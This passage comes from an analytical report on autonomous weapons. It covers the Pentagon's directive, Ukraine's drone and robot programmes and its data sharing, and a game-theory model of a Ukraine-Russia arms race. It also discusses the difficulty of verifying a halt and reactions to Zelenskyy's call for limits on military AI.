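The directive wouldn't ban any of the four outright. The Bakhmut drones might fail the review because they attacked everything they found and nobody could stop them, but no rule requires that result, and three officials would decide. The Zaporizhzhia drone is hard to classify because the directive counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected a "specific target group", and a lawyer could argue that the tanks at one petrol station are such a group. The Pentagon might then treat a drone that picked its own tank much like a guided missile.

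The senior review doesn't cover software that only proposes targets to people. This is a large omission because the Post reported that US forces used a chatbot from the American company Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. A large staff could have checked each target properly, but the directive doesn't specify how long a check should take. The human review clause that the United States helped to delete in Geneva would have covered this kind of use.

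The Post also noted that several of the deleted clauses resembled parts of the 2023 directive. Washington therefore seems to object less to the safeguards than to other countries having a say in them. A government can rewrite its own policy at any time but needs the agreement of the other members to change a treaty.

In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The deadline fell between 30 August and 28 September, depending on the signing date. The Pentagon had published no new version by late September. Reports from November mention a new Autonomous Warfare Command and a working group on autonomous weapons, but no new directive, so the 2023 text is presumably still in force.

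When the Pentagon issues a new version, it could keep the phrase about human judgement, which is flexible, and still loosen the policy a great deal by exempting more weapons from the senior review or letting less senior officials carry it out.

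## Ukraine builds the weapons it asks the world to slow down

Ukraine's defence ministry has rules on human approval, but it doesn't appear to have published anything like the Pentagon's directive. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an August 2026 article from the government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that the rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. It also reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework on the use of autonomous weapons. Both reports can be true if the rules are internal orders, but then outsiders can't tell which weapons the rules cover, who can grant exceptions, or what happens to a unit that ignores them.

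### What counts as human approval in Ukraine

Ukraine has no formal definition of "autonomous weapons system" in law or policy, according to CSIS. Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" for any drone without a crew, or for one whose only autonomous function is navigation. The habit has spread to the foreign press. A photo caption in eNCA's *Military shake-up poses little threat to Ukraine's drone revolution* (2026), an AFP report, says that "autonomous weapons" have come to dominate the war, though pilots still fly most of the drones.

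The phrase "human in the loop" is also imprecise. CSIS describes Ukraine's version as one that lets operators override the machine, which is strictly "human on the loop." CSIS also says that people still make the decisions to engage, so approval before each attack seems to be the normal practice. But a ministry could probably loosen that practice and still call it "human in the loop."

No serving Ukrainian official seems to have argued in public for removing human approval altogether. Danylo Tsvok, the head of the ministry's AI centre, has come closest, with his exception for gun turrets where no friendly troops are near. In a Reuters interview carried by AsiaOne, he said that people might come to slow decisions down and asked how they could keep up with the decisions that autonomous systems propose, but he did not make a proposal. In LB.ua's *Питання не в тому як досягти 100 автономності*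 (2026), the Ukrainian original of his June interview, he calls AI an asymmetric answer to the enemy's greater numbers. The headline comes from his remark that the question is not how to reach 100% autonomy.

Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument". He thinks operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the AI's speed and authority. An operator who is right to agree with the AI pleases everyone, while one who is right to overrule it changes very little. The experiments on automation bias partly support him, but people in them still kept their own answer in at least a third of the cases where a robot contradicted them. Even a weak check can still matter when there are this many attacks. Delta recorded about 200,000 confirmed strikes in June 2026, so refusing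 only one proposal in a hundred would prevent roughly 2,000 strikes a month.

### Robots, drones and battlefield data

Three days after Zelenskyy's speech, Mykhailo Fedorov, whom Zelenskyy had dismissed as defence minister in July, announced an "Army of Robots" meant to replace people on the battlefield. Farrell (2026) reports in *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative* that the project will combine investment, production and research, and that Fedorov modelled it on the Army of Drones he launched in 2022. Fedorov has set two targets with deadlines in 2027. He wants robots to take a Russian position without infantry within a year, according to YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026), and a humanoid robot to kill a Russian soldier within six months, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Former Ukrainian defense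 minister unveils 'Army of Robots'*.

These are a former minister's ambitions, and a machine can replace a soldier without taking over the soldier's decisions. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones but no infantry. CSIS calls it the first fully unmanned operation, but people steered all the machines remotely. A humanoid robot could also kill a soldier with an operator choosing the target.

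Still, Ukraine's military wants more autonomy almost everywhere else. In the long term, it aims to automate wherever that helps it fight, from intelligence to the steps before an attack, and to limit human input to the decision to engage. CSIS drew this from interviews with officials and manufacturers because it wasn't in any formal strategy.

It's hard to say how much Ukraine spends on military AI, because most of it is a cheap part of an otherwise ordinary drone. In 2024 the armed forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million that Ukraine built that year. By December 2026 hundreds of thousands of drones carried products from the makers of the Lupynis alone, though some of those drones had only the camera.

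Ukraine also shares its battlefield data. In May 2026, after meeting Palantir's chief executive, Fedorov said partners could train their models on data from a real war while Ukraine got autonomous systems faster, according to The Insider. The Brave1 Dataroom project lets allied countries train software on such data. The policy continued under Fedorov's successor, Yevhen Khmara. He signed a letter of intent on military AI with Denmark, Ukrinform reported on 18 November 2026, the same week as the Geneva conference on autonomous weapons. A separate agreement gave Denmark's defence AI centre access to Avengers Labs, where developers train AI models.

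Sharing this data is harder to reconcile with the speech than building drones is. Ukraine needs drones to defend itself, but data that improves other countries' military AI speeds up the development Zelenskyy asked the world to slow. In return, Ukraine gets money, technology and allies, which it may not feel able to refuse.

A country can build weapons and ask for limits on them without being hypocritical. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear missiles around 1970 while both were adding warheads. A better test of Ukraine's sincerity is whether it would accept a limit that also bound Russia, and there is little evidence either way. In the main accounts of the speech, Zelenskyy does not offer to pause any Ukrainian programme in return.

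### The survival argument

Dignitas Ukraine's *Are we anywhere near Skynet-like drones swarming the frontlines?*, a blog post from a Ukrainian fund that supports drone projects, attributes military AI to a "pragmatic necessity to innovate for survival". Put together with what officials say, the case for building goes roughly like this:

1. Russia will build AI weapons whatever Ukraine does.
2. Autonomy gives an army an advantage.
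3. Ukraine has the smaller army and is fighting for its existence, so it can't give up that advantage alone.
4. So only a halt that binds both sides, or peace, can slow Ukraine down.

There is good evidence that Russia won't hold back. It has used drones that probably choose their own targets and has blocked binding rules in Geneva. Its first known use of AI in the war, in March 2022, was a crude fake video of Zelenskyy telling his troops to surrender. Within three years, Russia had partly built AI into the drones it uses to attack Ukrainian cities, according to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*.

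It is harder to show that Russia would have done the same whatever Ukraine did. More than two years before the speech, Newsweek quoted Samuel Bendett, who studies military robotics, as saying that AI in Ukraine was in use "without significant obstacles or guardrails". A Russian planner could read that and make the same argument about Ukraine. By January 2026 both armies had drones that could increasingly fly, hunt and strike with little human control, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report.

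The claim that AI gives an army an advantage is true for flying drones to their targets, but mostly untested for choosing those targets. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%, so a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Soldiers can learn to use such drones in half an hour to a day. Azhnyuk told NPR that AI can make an army "10,000 times more effective" against a much stronger enemy, though this is more a figure of speech than a measurement. But an army can get all these benefits while a person still picks the target, so they don't show what it would gain by removing that person's approval.

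Dignitas Ukraine also says Ukraine can't train pilots as fast as the front needs them. Software from the Ukrainian start-up Swarmer lets a small crew control many drones at once, and has been tested with up to 25. As with interceptors, one person could approve that many attacks in about two minutes, so the pilot shortage is a much better reason to automate the flying than the approval. Removing approval helps mainly when the link fails before anyone has seen a target. That advantage is real, but nobody has published a good measure of it. In the only reported Ukrainian test, near Bakhmut, ten drones seem to have hit about three targets.

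Khmara has called the war "existential", according to UNITED24 Media's *Who Is Yevhen Khmara, Ukraine’s New Defense Minister*. Hoskins thinks that a country in such a war will use whatever means it can, and that this will always conflict with humanitarian law to some extent. Steve Wright, a British drone expert, told Newsweek that nobody can be sure an AI won't do something unexpected and unsafe. He said Western countries were working hard on that problem, but Ukrainians didn't have the luxury.

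Countries fighting for survival don't always use every weapon they have. Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union all had poison gas in the Second World War and largely kept it off the battlefield, even when they were losing, because they feared retaliation and doubted that gas would help them much. Autonomous drones are probably more useful than gas was, so this precedent doesn't show that Ukraine will hold back.

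Ukraine could slow down without a mutual halt or peace, because it can keep any limit that barely weakens its ability to fight. It cannot give up attack drones, which Fedorov said account for over 95% of its battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). But a rule that a person must approve every attack on people or vehicles would affect few of those strikes today, because people already approve nearly all of them.

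### The arms race as a game

The prisoner's dilemma is a standard model of this problem in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose each country either builds weapons that attack without human approval or holds back. Each cell below gives Ukraine's result first, then Russia's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | Russia holds back | Russia builds |
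|---|---|---|
| **Ukraine holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Ukraine builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Russia holds back, Ukraine gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If Russia builds, Ukraine gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. Ukraine therefore does better by building, whichever Russia chooses, and the same is true of Russia. Both build and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. A promise to hold back doesn't solve this, because each side would gain by breaking it.

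Zelenskyy's appeal makes sense in this model, because Ukraine can build these weapons while sincerely wanting neither country to. Peace would reduce what a country gains from building them and would end the testing. Tsvok told Reuters that the war is where developers can find out whether their systems work. But a ceasefire that nobody trusted could give both armies time to build more.

The war also goes on from month to month, so each side can punish the other for cheating. Suppose both agree to hold back, and each will build permanently if it catches the other. A cheat gets 4 a month instead of 3 until the other side notices, then 2 instead of 3 for ever after. Let *d* be how much each month counts compared with the month before, which is less than 1 because the agreement might collapse anyway. If cheating stays hidden for *k* months, then:

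- the cheat gains (1 − *d*^*k*) / (1 − *d*) before the other side notices
- the cheat loses *d*^*k* / (1 − *d*) afterwards

Neither side gains by cheating as long as *d*^*k* is at least one half. With *d* at 0.9, the agreement holds if each side can detect cheating within six months (0.9⁶ is 0.53) but fails if detection takes seven (0.48). With *d* at 0.7, it fails if detection takes even two months. A government that fears losing the war soon has a low *d* and is more tempted to cheat, so the other side would need to be able to detect cheating sooner to trust a deal.

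### Where the model may fail

The payoffs may differ for the two countries. A Ukrainian defeat could end Ukraine as an independent state, while Russia would survive a failed invasion. And if AI helps Ukraine offset Russia's larger army, a halt on both sides would leave Ukraine fighting that army without it. Ukraine's payoff might then be 3 when both build and 2 when both hold back, in which case it should refuse a mutual halt even if inspectors could guarantee it. People who defend Ukraine's programme as an asymmetric advantage and also say that both countries would be better off stopping need to explain how both claims can be true.

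Zelenskyy may be asking for a halt now because he expects Russia to catch up and then build more. An expert told GZERO Media in early 2025 that Ukraine was still ahead in software, helped by a bigger pool of engineers, but that the two sides were in a constant race. Russia has since fielded the V2U and tested autonomous Molniyas.

The model also has only two players. Ukraine and Russia could both stop while American, Chinese and Turkish companies went on selling similar weapons. It treats each country as one decision-maker, but a single brigade with a good programmer might use an autonomous drone against its government's wishes.

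Finally, the two sides could limit some autonomous weapons without halting them all. If both allowed autonomous interceptors but required human approval for attacks on people, each would give up much less than under a full halt and would gain less by cheating. That would make the agreement easier to keep, but checking compliance would still be almost as hard.

### Why a halt would be hard to check

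Inspectors could count nuclear missiles because silos are large and don't move. The limit on autonomous drones would often be a software setting. An inspector who opened two drones would find the same camera, computer and recognition network in both, even if only one waited for a pilot's approval. A technician could change the setting the day after the inspection.

The inspector might not be able to read the software either. CSIS says Ukraine encrypts it to stop Russia from copying it, and counts this as one of Ukraine's main advantages. Letting foreign inspectors read the code would put that advantage at risk.

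Inspecting a random sample of drones could easily miss those set to attack without approval. Ukraine's target for 2026 was about seven million FPV drones. If 10,000 of them were set to attack this way, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have only about a 35% chance of finding at least one. They would also need both armies' permission to examine drones during the war.

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking the attacks instead of the drones. Armies would keep a sealed electronic record of each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered, and send an international body a short code generated from the record. The code would reveal nothing secret, but any change to the record would produce a different code. If the body later had reason to question an attack, it could demand the record and use the code to check that nobody had edited it.

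This would suit a drone like the Lupynis quite well. The pilot's video and the lock-on command pass through the control station, which survives the explosion, so jamming in the last 500 metres wouldn't destroy the evidence. But an army could choose not to record an illegal attack. To catch this, inspectors would have to find a strike on the ground that matched no record, and with hundreds of thousands of strikes a month, they would never examine most of them.

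Another possibility is to put a lock on drones that requires a new code for each attack. Some American nuclear weapons have needed a code before they can be armed since the 1960s. But a drone's lock works only if the manufacturer builds it in and nobody removes it, and an army that meant to cheat would buy drones without one.

Limits that inspectors can check from the outside of a drone may be more practical. A drone with no antenna and no fibre can't receive approval in flight, and Ukrainian investigators found neither on the later V2Us or on the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. A rule that every drone hunting for vehicles or people must carry a working link would at least let anyone with a wreck spot an obvious breach. The rule would miss drones that had a link nobody used. It would also have to exempt weapons that fly to a fixed point chosen before launch, and anyone breaking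 the rule could claim that their drone was one of those.

### Reactions to the warning

Azhnyuk told NPR that people have worried about destructive weapons "since the invention of fire or steel", and that a human ultimately decides how to use any tool. He called his drones "sort of calculators", no more likely to rise up than a warehouse of artillery shells. But Zelenskyy's warning was about who makes decisions, not about a revolt. People do decide how to use an autonomous drone, but deciding to search an area is much less specific than deciding to hit a particular truck. If people control how tools are used, governments can agree on how to use autonomous drones, so Azhnyuk's view is compatible with the rules Zelenskyy asked for in 2025.

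Ukrainian arms makers told РБК-Україна that AI is already in everyday use in war. They pointed to target recognition, navigation without satellites and the control of drone swarms. They are right, but an army can use all three while a person still approves every attack, and the makers say most systems require that approval. Their examples confirm that AI is spreading but don't show that machines have begun to make the decision Zelenskyy was most worried about. Dmytro Sofyna of Winstars.AI added that the more serious consequences may appear where nobody expects them now.

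Rights advocates who spoke to The Washington Post, as summarised by РБК-Україна, expect weaker international limits to bring more civilian deaths, less accountability and a faster move to riskier automated war. The usual reply is that AI will be more careful than exhausted soldiers. CSIS says software does not suffer from the fatigue, stress and uneven skill of people at the front. It also says the software can counter decoys that fool the human eye and recognises targets in combat from an average of one kilometre, up from 300 metres.

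Most of this evidence is about reaching the target, though, and civilians' safety depends on the army choosing the right one. CSIS itself notes that strike precision is "not very high", and that Ukrainian forces expect a drone with autonomous navigation to land within a reasonable radius, not on an exact point. A fair test would give tired soldiers and the software the same difficult video and count how often each mistook a civilian for a target. No public test of this kind seems to exist.

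Even if the software won that test, the rights advocates could still be right about civilian deaths. If it made half as many mistakes per attack but let an army attack three times as often, the number of wrongful attacks would rise by 50%. The precision argument is also a better case for adding software than for removing people. An army could require both the software and the pilot to approve an attack, so that it would be called off if the software recognised an ambulance or the pilot saw a child.

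Some people heard the speech mainly as a plea for pressure on Russia. The UN's news story put that pressure in its headline, and most of the speech was about Russia. Zelenskyy had a motive to present peace as a way to protect everybody from killer robots, because governments with little interest in Ukraine may still fear the weapons. But he had asked for global rules on military AI a year earlier, when he gave no date for peace, so the worry is probably also genuine. He could show how much he wants the limits for their own sake by offering to keep human approval for every attack on people if Russia did the same. Ukraine would give up little, since its ministry already forbids fully autonomous attacks.
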